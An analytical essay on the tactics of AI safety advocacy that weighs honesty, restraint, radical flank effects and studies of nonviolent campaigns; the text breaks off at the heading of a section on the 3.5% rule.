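Alexander introduced the term "asymmetric weapon" in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) for a method that works better for the side that is right. In a fair debate, that side can produce stronger evidence and cite more experts. Violence and skilful film-making give it no such advantage. Without asymmetric weapons, he writes, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence." For example, a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander expects the two films to be equally convincing if the film-makers are equally good.

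The obvious objection is that good arguments often lose. Alexander was answering Nathan Robinson's *“Debate” Versus Persuasion* (Current Affairs, 2017), which argues that debate is a contest of persuasion and that logic is only one way to win it. Robinson complained that someone who presents evidence to Donald Trump may be told in reply that they founded ISIS.

Alexander concedes that honest debate is slow, reaches few people, and works only on those who argue in good faith. His conditions for it include two people who have chosen to talk, mutual respect, an agreed subject, and no cheering audience. A congressional hearing meets few of these conditions, and a television advertisement meets none. He even says people should use symmetric weapons too, because the other side will.

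His best evidence that facts matter comes from a dispute among researchers. Nyhan and Reifler had found that correcting a false belief could make people hold it more firmly, and Porter and Wood had found the opposite. The four then ran a larger study together and found that corrections did not backfire in most cases. This shows that facts can change beliefs, but not that the side with better evidence wins votes.

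Honest argument may give the side that is right only a small advantage in any one contest, and a small advantage shows mainly over many contests. If it raises that side's chance of winning each contest from 50% to 52%, the side will win most of five contests about 54% of the time, most of 101 about 66% of the time, and most of 1,001 about 90% of the time. Alexander is hoping for this gradual build-up, but advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years may have time for only five contests.

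Honest argument has a mixed record in AI policy, and seems to have worked when officials were willing to listen. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits experts' meetings with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, for the British AI safety institute and an international summit. In 2023, he says, politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted it explained. Later they thought they understood it, and many had already taken sides, so the same briefings achieved less.

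A campaign that MIRI launched in November 2026 shows how hard it is to take such arguments to a mass audience. It includes a cinema video with the message that superintelligence threatens everything people love. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would be dangerous, so all the emotion goes into persuading viewers that extinction is bad, which they already believe. Another user thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. The video is honest if MIRI believes its message, but a company could make an equally moving one about the diseases that AI will cure. So advocates can keep a rule against lying and still depend on a symmetric weapon, meaning one that works equally well for their opponents.

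In the autumn of 2026, critics used Alexander's own principles against him in a dispute about whether companies should stop building AI, rather than about how to campaign. He had attacked what he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the view that safety-minded companies should halt and their employees resign even if rivals carry on. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, but if that fails, he wants the most careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a worldwide pause is unlikely but thought that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, said that Alexander had ignored better versions of SURA, in which a company pauses, moves staff to safety and product work,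 and resumes if nobody follows. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called the fallback plan "the exact opposite" of Alexander's earlier ideals, because it has self-declared good people racing to build dangerous AI before bad people do. Alexander answered that the better side need not surrender when bargaining fails, and again used Ukraine as an example. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead compared the careful companies to Mexican citizens who plan to overthrow their government before the drug cartels can. Buterin's charge is partly unfair, since the 2017 essay did allow symmetric weapons. But the fallback plan depends on the companies being right that they are the good side, and Alexander's earlier essays warned against that kind of certainty.

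### When honesty demands bolder speech

A rule against deceit can make a campaign more radical. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe criticise advocates who privately want to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) but publicly support milder measures because they consider a halt infeasible. (Leahy co-founded Conjecture, the startup from which ControlAI grew.) Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every statement is literally true.

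Leahy and Gabe's main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to meet certain safety conditions as its models become more powerful. They say that many safety advocates praised these policies far more loudly than they called for the halt they privately wanted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then used the policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Gabe kept hearing that hardly anyone in AI safety agreed with them, although many people had expressed agreement in private.

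If Leahy and Gabe are right, tactical moderation creates a collective problem. Each person who moderates what they say gains a little influence but makes anyone who speaks plainly look stranger. Leahy and Gabe accept that the first people to speak openly will suffer for it, but they expect the penalty to shrink as more people do the same.

A commenter objected that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest, and that calling it a "lie" stretches the word. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they do not hide their preference for $20. That seems right, and it suggests that an advocate can honestly support a modest bill on testing AI models if she also tells officials that she would prefer a halt. She risks officials remembering only that she wants a halt and forgetting that she supports the bill.

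Plain speech of this kind can still be civil. In *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, Alfour (2023) argues that Alexander's 2014 essay confuses breaking the norms of civilisation with being unpleasant. ControlAI's attacks on the AI safety establishment, for example, are unpleasant but do not break rules against lying or violence.

### Trust that is hard to win back

Restraint may also lead people to trust a movement more. In the contest example, enough trust could make up for the disadvantage of refusing some tactics, but nobody has measured whether restraint earns that much trust.

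Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, gives a reason to doubt that outsiders notice the restraint. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants. Outsiders can't check its motives, so they judge it by who gains power and push back. Ngo's examples of this pushback include criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He recommends work that looks more legitimate, such as informing the public or designing ways to keep anyone from gaining too much control over AI.

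If Ngo is right, advocates who avoid marches and talk quietly to officials may consider themselves restrained while outsiders see them as a well-funded lobby. A later reviewer of his post doubted that better behaviour would help much, because American politics will probably polarise any issue that becomes prominent enough.

Leicht draws nearly the opposite lesson from the need for trust. He opposes a popular movement because of its likely results, not because he objects to mass politics as such. Useful AI policies change as the technology changes, but members of a mass movement often see a change of demands as betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded by uniting very different people behind one goal, and Leicht notes that they could not easily have moved on to another. Progress on AI safety is also hard to see because nobody can observe the risk of extinction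 falling, whereas road safety campaigners can watch deaths fall and move from seat belts to speed limits.

Leicht also fears that organising would make real public support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because the popular opposition seemed genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 activists only as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. If politicians learn that AI safety donors recruited the 5,000, he argues, they may dismiss the spontaneous support as well. Senior officials were already tracking the donors' money when he wrote.

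A movement would also commit excesses that opponents could blame on every AI safety organisation. Leicht recalls how much the field suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who gave heavily to effective altruist causes before his conviction for fraud. Leicht would prefer separate groups for narrower constituencies, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

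Leicht's two essays do not fit together well. In the earlier one, he says experts had already lost their reputation for neutrality because their positions on California's SB 1047 were public. In the later one, he says a movement would put two assets at risk, expert credibility and public support. If the earlier essay is right, advocates have less to lose by going public.

The narrow groups Leicht proposes as an alternative can take money from the same donors, so opponents can accuse them of being fake as well. Leicht likes that the public would not see them mainly as AI safety groups. That is honest if their members care most about artists or workers, but if their founders mainly fear extinction, they are hiding their beliefs in the way that Leahy and Gabe condemn.

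Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the fear behind Leicht's case. She thinks her colleagues treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" whose awakening could lead to anything, while she considers public involvement fairly safe. She also thinks that regulating too little is far more dangerous than regulating too much, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down. If she is right, a crude movement's mistakes would do little harm. But some crude rules might not slow the most dangerous work at all, and a movement that put its energy into them would have less left for better ones.

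Movements can sometimes regain lost trust. AI safety groups survived the Bankman-Fried scandal and have since attracted larger marches and tens of thousands of signatures. However, public support does not mean that officials trust them, and a movement that expects superintelligence soon may not have years to repair its reputation.

### The reasoned case against violence

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post, addresses the idea that someone who is sure AI will kill everyone might rationally support violence. It lists eighteen reasons why violence would make catastrophe more likely.

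Several advocates of restraint suggest that violence would fail to stop AI. Thousands of researchers work on it across several continents, backed by trillions of dollars, and attacks would probably just move the people and money to more secure places. Governments regard AI as vital to national security and have far more force than any group of activists.

The author also argues against violence because of the reaction it would provoke. Governments would start to treat AI safety as a security threat and make decisions about it in secret. Frightened executives would probably speed up development, and companies would have an excuse to cancel outside audits and remove whistleblower protections. Employees who raised concerns would look like potential attackers. The author expects China's government to break off contact with any movement linked to violence, which could end the hope of an international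 agreement.

One commenter objected that attackers might choose computing equipment over people, that small groups sometimes have advantages against states, and that environmental extremists seem to have done little harm to mainstream climate groups. The choice of target matters less than this suggests, because hospitals and emergency services rely on some of the same cloud providers as AI companies. Damage to equipment could therefore kill people too, and governments would react to either kind of attack. The comparison with environmentalists is more serious because it raises doubt about whether the public blames moderates for what extremists do, and only evidence from past movements can settle that.

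The eighteen reasons are forecasts, and a reader could dispute any one of them. But violence would help only if it slowed AI everywhere, did not provoke governments into making things worse, and left an international agreement possible. Even if each condition had a 30% chance, which seems generous, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3%.

Another commenter pointed out that people who support terrorism are unlikely to reply in public, so the author would never hear their best counterarguments. The author agreed, and admitted leaving out the strongest case for violence for fear of being quoted out of context. A list of forecasts may therefore fail to persuade the few people who most need persuading. People who think killing is wrong don't need a forecast to reject it, but anyone else can still consider Alexander's point about assassins, that most people who have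 felt so certain were mistaken.

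## The case for dividing the work between radicals and moderates

One view is that AI safety groups don't all need to adopt the same tactical limits, though people who want the limits dropped and people who want them kept both tend to assume that they do. PauseAI can keep its marches lawful while Stop AI blocks doors, and each may achieve more because the other exists. If that is right, one group's restraint does the movement little harm, because another group will use the tactics it refuses.

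*Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, an interview study of how Black Lives Matter activists justify riots, found that many of them saw Malcolm X and Martin Luther King as complementary rather than opposed. Sociologists often make a similar claim about movements in general, but Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, observed that they rarely test it.

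Most of the tests that do exist measure the radical flank effect, which is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates that radicals cause. Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that "radical" is a relative term, because it depends on which groups' aims, language and tactics outside audiences regard as legitimate. A group can therefore be seen as radical in one decade and moderate in the next.

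### How radicals could help or hurt

The most familiar mechanism is contrast. Waging Nonviolence (2022) gives the example of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group whose members have blocked roads. An older, more conventional group such as Friends of the Earth looks reasonable by comparison.

Radicals may also give moderates bargaining leverage. Officials facing disruption they can't easily stop have a reason to settle, and they would rather settle with the moderates. One Black Lives Matter activist said, "A protest only works with the threat of a riot." Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) recounts a milder example from American labour history: some historians hold that the eight-hour day became negotiable only after socialists had organised more radical unions.

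Radicals could bring moderates both attention and money. When a blockade gets into the news, a moderate group can explain the issue to reporters who would not otherwise have called. Donors alarmed by the radicals may give to the moderates in the hope of helping them prevail over the radicals.

But the public may blame everyone in the movement for what its most extreme members do. Governments may react with laws that restrict peaceful protesters too. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries have tightened their protest laws in response to climate activism. If radicals make protest dangerous, ordinary supporters may stay at home. And when police attack unarmed marchers, public outrage often helps the marchers, but that outrage is much weaker if the government can point to armed people on the same side.

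Several of these effects can happen at once. A blockade might make voters warmer towards moderates but less willing to march, and finding out which effect is larger requires evidence.

### Haines and the money for civil rights groups

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", asked in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) and a later book whether Black militancy had frightened white supporters away from moderate civil rights organisations, as many people believed. He collected figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970 (gifts and grants from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government). Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, ranks the National Urban League as the most moderate, followed by the NAACP and then King's Southern Christian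 Leadership Conference, with the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) as the most radical.

The movement's total income rose steeply in the 1960s. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while SNCC and CORE generally received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He argued that they had also helped the moderates win legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both met old demands of the moderate organisations. In his view, officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones.

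Waging Nonviolence relies on Haines's work when it calls the radical flank effect "fairly well demonstrated in history", but this overstates the evidence. Morgan points out that 46% of the outside income in Haines's data is estimated or missing. Morgan also objects that Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but leaves both groups out of the income figures.

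Donors may have had other reasons to give more. At the Ford Foundation, grants relating to African Americans grew from 2.5% of domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that this coincided with new leadership, and that staff were pressing to support racial justice more openly. The new leaders may have been reacting to unrest in American cities, so this doesn't refute Haines. But the moderates' income would also have risen if foundations had simply come to care more about racial justice, and yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

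More funding also does not necessarily mean more success. Chenoweth and Schock criticise Haines for treating funding as an outcome, and cite evidence that violent protests in the same period moved nearby voters towards the Republicans.

Social Change Lab, summarising Haines, gives King's organisation as an example of a radical group that brought money to the NAACP. It broke segregation laws openly and trained its members not to hit back. To the extent that Haines's data show a benefit from groups like that, they offer AI safety advocates evidence for disciplined civil disobedience but little for rioting.

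### Radical tactics and radical demands in experiments

Experiments can establish cause better than historical accounts can, because researchers randomly assign who hears about the radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 American participants and one on climate change with 1,656.

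Every participant read about two groups, one after the other. The first group's demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical, while the second group was always the same moderate one. In the climate experiment, the first group's moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and its radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and its radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

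Support for the moderate group was higher when the first group used radical tactics. It rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment, and from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants were also slightly more willing to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions (53.1 against 48.9). Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment.

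The results fit the contrast explanation. Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. The effect did not depend on which party they favoured. However, the researchers measured these attitudes rather than controlling them, so people may have identified with the group because they supported it, rather than the reverse.

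In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. That may still be a good trade if the moderates are the ones who negotiate with governments, but the radicals lose about four times as much support as the moderates gain.

The gain would also offset little of the disadvantage of restraint in the earlier contest example, where a group whose permitted tactics were 0.7 times as effective won 41% of the time. If a percentage increase in support raised effectiveness by the same percentage, the climate group's gain of about 5.5% would raise 0.7 to 0.74, and the chance of winning from 41% to about 42.5%.

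Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made it easier to contrast the two groups, because participants learned about them within minutes of each other. With more time in between, people might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones. The experiments also didn't include anyone trying to persuade participants that the two groups were the same, as a movement's opponents would. The comparison movement had two moderate groups, so the experiments can't show whether moderates do better with a radical flank than with no other group.

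### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect in a real campaign, in a study that Markus Ostarek and colleagues published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the protests and surveyed 1,415 of them again just afterwards.

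The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.14 points more identification with the group (p = 0.004) and 0.09 points more support for it (p = 0.007).

Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points, because 87% of people had already heard of the group. Each point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points of support, so even if that link is entirely causal, greater awareness explains a gain of only about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the total rise of 0.06.

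Some of the rest may have come from COP27, the United Nations climate conference held in the same fortnight. Social Change Lab argues that the conference can't explain everything, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. This is some evidence against the conference being the full explanation, but someone who read more climate news that fortnight would probably have learned more about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

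Support for climate policies also rose, but not more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It rose slightly less among them, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). There was weak evidence that people who already viewed Friends of the Earth unfavourably became less supportive of climate policies, while those who viewed it favourably became more supportive. A disruptive protest may therefore increase support for a moderate organisation without increasing support for its policies.

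### Attempts to repeat the result

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found a much larger effect in an experiment with 485 participants. According to *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, British participants read an invented newspaper article about students protesting their university's cuts to plant-based catering. In one version, both student groups were peaceful. In another, the main group was peaceful, but the smaller one harassed people who would not sign its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. In a third, both groups were violent.

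Support for the peaceful main group averaged 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found. In a second experiment, with 455 Americans and a protest against fracking, the moderates' gain was not significant overall, though people who sympathised with the cause leaned towards them. That experiment showed more clearly that the radicals lost support compared with the moderates.

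Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the student experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the original). The sample was small, but even the top of the margin of error, which runs from about −0.32 to 0.38, is below the original result. Kane suggests that the samples may explain the difference, since the original was more female and more conservative.

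Larger studies have also found no general benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment in which participants read about either a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure, or no protest. The extreme protests did not benefit a more moderate group. They also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it more. In Germany, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared a demonstration in a park with one that blocked the street beside it. The blockade lowered approval of the protesters' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. It did not change support for their demands or feelings about Fridays for Future, the more moderate youth climate movement.

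An Austrian experiment may help explain why results vary so much. According to *They're going too far*, the presence of radicals raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. When the moderates endorsed those actions, they gained no support.

| Study | Participants | Radical tactics | Effect on moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
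| Simpson and colleagues | 1,116 and 1,656 Americans | Property damage; stones thrown at cars; calls for violence | Small gain in both experiments |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 British adults, surveyed twice | Motorway disruption | Small gain among people who became more aware of the radicals |
| Dasch and colleagues, first experiment | 485 | Harassment; an injured guard | Gain of half a standard deviation |
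| Kane | 127 Americans | The same | No detectable change |
| Dasch and colleagues, second experiment | 455 Americans | Riot and vandalism | No significant gain overall |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French adults | Occupation, blockade, damage | No gain |
| *They're going too far* | 1,407 Austrian adults | Radical climate action | Gain only when moderates distanced themselves |
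| Joly and colleagues | 1,698 people in Germany | Street blockade | No change |

None of these experiments found that radicals reduced support for a separate moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results from two smaller studies in Australia and Britain. People who read about activists blockading and spray-painting property thought worse of those activists, but no worse of the wider climate movement. The French result is the main reason for caution, because the policies lost support even though the moderate group did not.

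Evidence from real news coverage is more mixed. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined German news articles and readers' comments about Fridays for Future and Last Generation, a group that glued its members to roads. After recent coverage of Last Generation, commenters on left-leaning sites became relatively more favourable to Fridays for Future, while commenters on right-leaning sites became relatively less favourable. In most cases, neither change lasted. Such a split could still hurt a movement that needs votes from both parties, even if average opinion stayed the same.

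Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research in 2025 and found many positive effects of radicals on moderates, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*. They thought a negative effect was more likely when radicals use violence. The review does not make the positive effect more certain than the individual studies do, especially since some of the largest studies found no effect.

### When the radicals are armed

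Chenoweth and Schock studied much more dangerous conflicts. Their sample was 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. During 48 of them, an armed group was also fighting, either within the movement or separately in the same country. A campaign counted as successful only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak.

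Campaigns with an armed flank succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% for those without one. With so few campaigns, the gap could be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the data are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 33 percentage points lower to 4 points higher with an armed flank. The rate was lowest, at 41%, when the armed group had come from inside the movement, but that difference did not hold up once Chenoweth and Schock controlled for other conditions.

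Chenoweth and Schock did find a clearer link with turnout. Campaigns with an armed flank averaged about 50,000 participants and those without one about 100,000, after adjusting for the size of the country. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. When Chenoweth and Schock included turnout in their model, the estimated disadvantage of an armed flank shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3. This is consistent with armed groups harming campaigns by reducing turnout, though neither estimate is statistically significant and the second covers only 80 campaigns. Causation could also run the other way, if people take up arms because too few are joining the protests.

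In another statistical study of nonviolent campaigns, published in 2015, Elizabeth Tompkins found that radical flanks made state repression more likely and more severe. That repression could explain some of the lower turnout.

Chenoweth and Schock also compared four campaigns in detail. Armed groups clearly harmed the failed 1988 uprising in Burma and the South African anti-apartheid campaign of 1952 to 1961. They both helped and hurt the Philippine campaign of the 1980s and the later, successful campaign in South Africa. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks, "but seldom because of them".

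An older study reached a similar result. William Gamson examined 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, and found that having more militant allies did not make the less militant groups more likely to succeed.

These findings are compatible with the experiments that favour radicals because the two kinds of study measure different things. Simpson and colleagues asked people at home how they felt about a group, and answering involved no risk or sacrifice. A campaign against a dictatorship has to persuade people to risk arrest or death, and an armed group raises that risk for everyone who turns up. Radicals could therefore make moderates more popular while reducing the number of people who march with them.

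The studies also differ in the radicals they cover. Just Stop Oil's climbers stopped traffic and hurt nobody, whereas every armed group inside the movements that Chenoweth and Schock studied had killed at least one opponent. Some participants in the experiments read about violence, but the group was invented, so no government could react by declaring an emergency. An experiment also ends within minutes, before donors, police and opposing politicians can respond. Campaign studies include all those responses, but researchers can't assign armed groups to movements at random, so these studies are better evidence of correlation than of causation.

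### Would a radical flank help AI safety?

No published study appears to have tested the effect of a radical flank on AI safety groups. The nearest evidence comes from the climate movement, which differs from AI safety in ways that affect the comparison.

The public has to know there are two groups before it can prefer one to the other. In Britain, almost everyone had heard of Just Stop Oil, and half the population already supported Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab itself cautioned that the effect may work best in large movements, where radicals and moderates are much easier to tell apart. AI safety protests have usually drawn dozens or at most a few hundred people. A voter who sees a headline about Stop AI may not know that PauseAI is a separate organisation, especially since their names are similar.

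Many people would see only the radicals. *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) points out that readers often come across a single report of one protest, with no moderate group for comparison. In its experiment, 1,907 people in Britain read one such report and then decided whether to give some of their earnings to a climate charity. An exploratory analysis of the neutrally worded reports linked radical tactics indirectly to smaller donations, because readers found the tactics less acceptable and less effective. Experiments that present both radicals and moderates are therefore a poor guide to how people will react if a blocked doorway is the first thing they learn about AI safety.

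Opponents would also try to convince the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. Simpson and colleagues expect the moderates' advantage to shrink, and possibly reverse, if opponents succeed. AI safety's opponents have plenty of money for advertising, and they could easily suggest a link between the movement and violence because the man accused of the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house had posted in PauseAI's forum.

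Officials and their staff are a more promising audience. A congressional aide who works on AI can probably tell MIRI from Stop AI, and might be glad to meet the more moderate group after a week of protests outside. Much of the movement's influence still comes from such meetings, so the contrast could help even if most voters never noticed it. But the experiments recruited members of the public, and nobody has shown that officials respond the same way.

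AI safety's best-known radicals may also be radical in the wrong respect, in their demands rather than their tactics. MIRI calls for a worldwide halt, but it campaigns with books, films and letters to representatives. Many advocates hope that such a drastic demand will make a bill on safety testing look modest. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands alone did not increase support for moderates. Those demands concerned meat and fossil fuels, which everyone understands, so the result may not carry over to a technology whose dangers are still unfamiliar. Still, it is the most direct evidence there is, and it gives little reason to think that asking for a halt makes a smaller request more popular.

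Stop AI combines radical tactics with radical demands, which may help moderates less than radical tactics alone. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 when their demands were also radical. The climate experiment, which used a longer scale, found a gain of 5.1 points with moderate demands and 2.6 with radical ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results are at most a reason to test the combination on AI.

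If Stop AI's blockades make everyone else seem reasonable, they could help an AI company that promises to regulate itself at least as much as a group that wants binding laws. Leahy and Gabe complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's voluntary safety policy to make a moratorium sound extreme.

Other mechanisms look weak for now. Blocking an office door for a morning barely disrupts an AI company, whose models keep training on computers elsewhere, so the company has no urgent reason to negotiate with PauseAI to end the protests. Haines's argument that radicals prompt outsiders to give money is also less likely to apply, because Coefficient Giving, the movement's main funder, worried about AI long before anyone blocked a door. Attention is the most plausible benefit, since reporters who cover a blockade may ask a more moderate group for comment.

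The research on campaigns gives no reason to expect armed or violent radicals to help, and any repression that followed could badly hurt a small movement. AI safety also depends on officials and company employees who could lose their jobs if others associated them with violence.

### Can moderates welcome what they refuse to do?

In the Austrian study, moderates gained only by criticising the radicals. This gives moderate groups an awkward incentive to condemn blockades in public while hoping for more of them. Simpson and colleagues come close to recommending this when they write that moderates may benefit from "strategically deploying and calling attention to radical flanks".

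A group is not dishonest if it benefits from a protest it sincerely opposes. PauseAI broke with Stop AI's founders over illegal direct action, and it would still be keeping its own rule if it gained members each time Stop AI blocked a door. But if PauseAI's leaders told donors that the blockades were useful and told reporters that they were deplorable, they would be lying by the standard that Leahy and Gabe set, however carefully they worded each statement. Giving the blockaders money or advance information would go further, because PauseAI would then be helping to do what it forbids its members to do.

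Whether a group can consistently welcome tactics it rules out for itself depends on why it rules them out. A group that avoids law-breaking only to protect its own reputation can be pleased when others do it, but a group that thinks law-breaking is wrong can't arrange for an ally to do it and claim to have kept the rule. Scott Alexander's test of considering what would happen if everyone did the same also counts against such arrangements. If every movement left its forbidden tactics to a friendly group, the rules would restrain nobody. An AI company could likewise keep its own advertisements truthful and pay someone else to spread lies about its critics.

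Distancing also carries a practical risk, because it works only while people believe it. A leaked message from PauseAI thanking Stop AI for a well-timed blockade would give opponents proof that the two groups were working together. Climate Matters recommends that radical and moderate groups emphasise the grievances they share, which they can do openly. PauseAI can agree with Stop AI that the companies are endangering everyone and still say that blocking doors is wrong, as long as it tells its donors the same thing.

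## Does renouncing violence help a movement win?

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about blocking doors, but both renounce violence. Stop AI does so partly for practical reasons, arguing that large nonviolent movements can win quickly. Political scientists have tested a similar claim against more than a century of uprisings. The best-known test began in 2006, when Erica Chenoweth, then a graduate student working on terrorism, attended a workshop on civil resistance. Chenoweth suspected that the workshop's success stories were outliers. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question, and they spent the next few years carrying it out.

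### Which campaigns count, and what counts as winning

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Almost all tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only organised series of actions with recognisable leaders, which ruled out isolated riots. They listed nonviolent campaigns from histories of protest and asked experts what was missing. They took the violent ones mainly from a dataset of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classed a campaign as violent if it used a significant amount of violence, even if many of its members were peaceful.

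A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth's later work allows one year from the campaign's peak. A campaign that won only major concessions, such as limited autonomy or a share of power, counted as a limited success. The standard is strict enough that India's independence movement was rated only a partial success, according to Harvard Magazine, because the British took more than a year to leave.

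By this measure, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. A book of the same title (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) concluded that armed revolt is rarely justifiable, even on strategic grounds. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns, 565 of which had ended by 2019, and found almost the same gap.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
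|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 (as of 2020) | Under 34% | 8% |

The data leave out movements for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. These are the movements most like AI safety advocacy.

### Why peaceful campaigns might win more often

Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the advantage of nonviolent movements mainly to higher participation. Far more people will join a strike or a march than will take up arms, because joining is less dangerous and raises fewer moral doubts. A larger and more varied movement can put more pressure on a government, and its members are more likely to have friends and relatives in the government.

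Those connections encourage soldiers, officials and business leaders to stop supporting the government. In Serbia in 2000, police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on the crowd. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. People who expect the opposition to kill them have much less reason to change sides.

The third mechanism is backlash against repression. A government can easily justify shooting at guerrillas, but if it shoots unarmed marchers it may lose supporters at home and abroad.

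Stephan and Chenoweth's own tests supported only some of this. When governments used force, the odds of full success in their logistic model were more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones, though the difference in success rates was smaller. Defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success, but nonviolent methods did not significantly increase such defections. Nonviolent campaigns coped with repression better than armed groups did, but repression did not help them, so the tests did not show that it backfired on the government.

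Their measure of defection covered only large-scale disobedience by security forces, so it would have missed civil servants or businesses that changed sides. Even so, the evidence for participation is stronger than the evidence for the other two mechanisms, which is a problem for a movement as small as AI safety.

### The 3.5% rule

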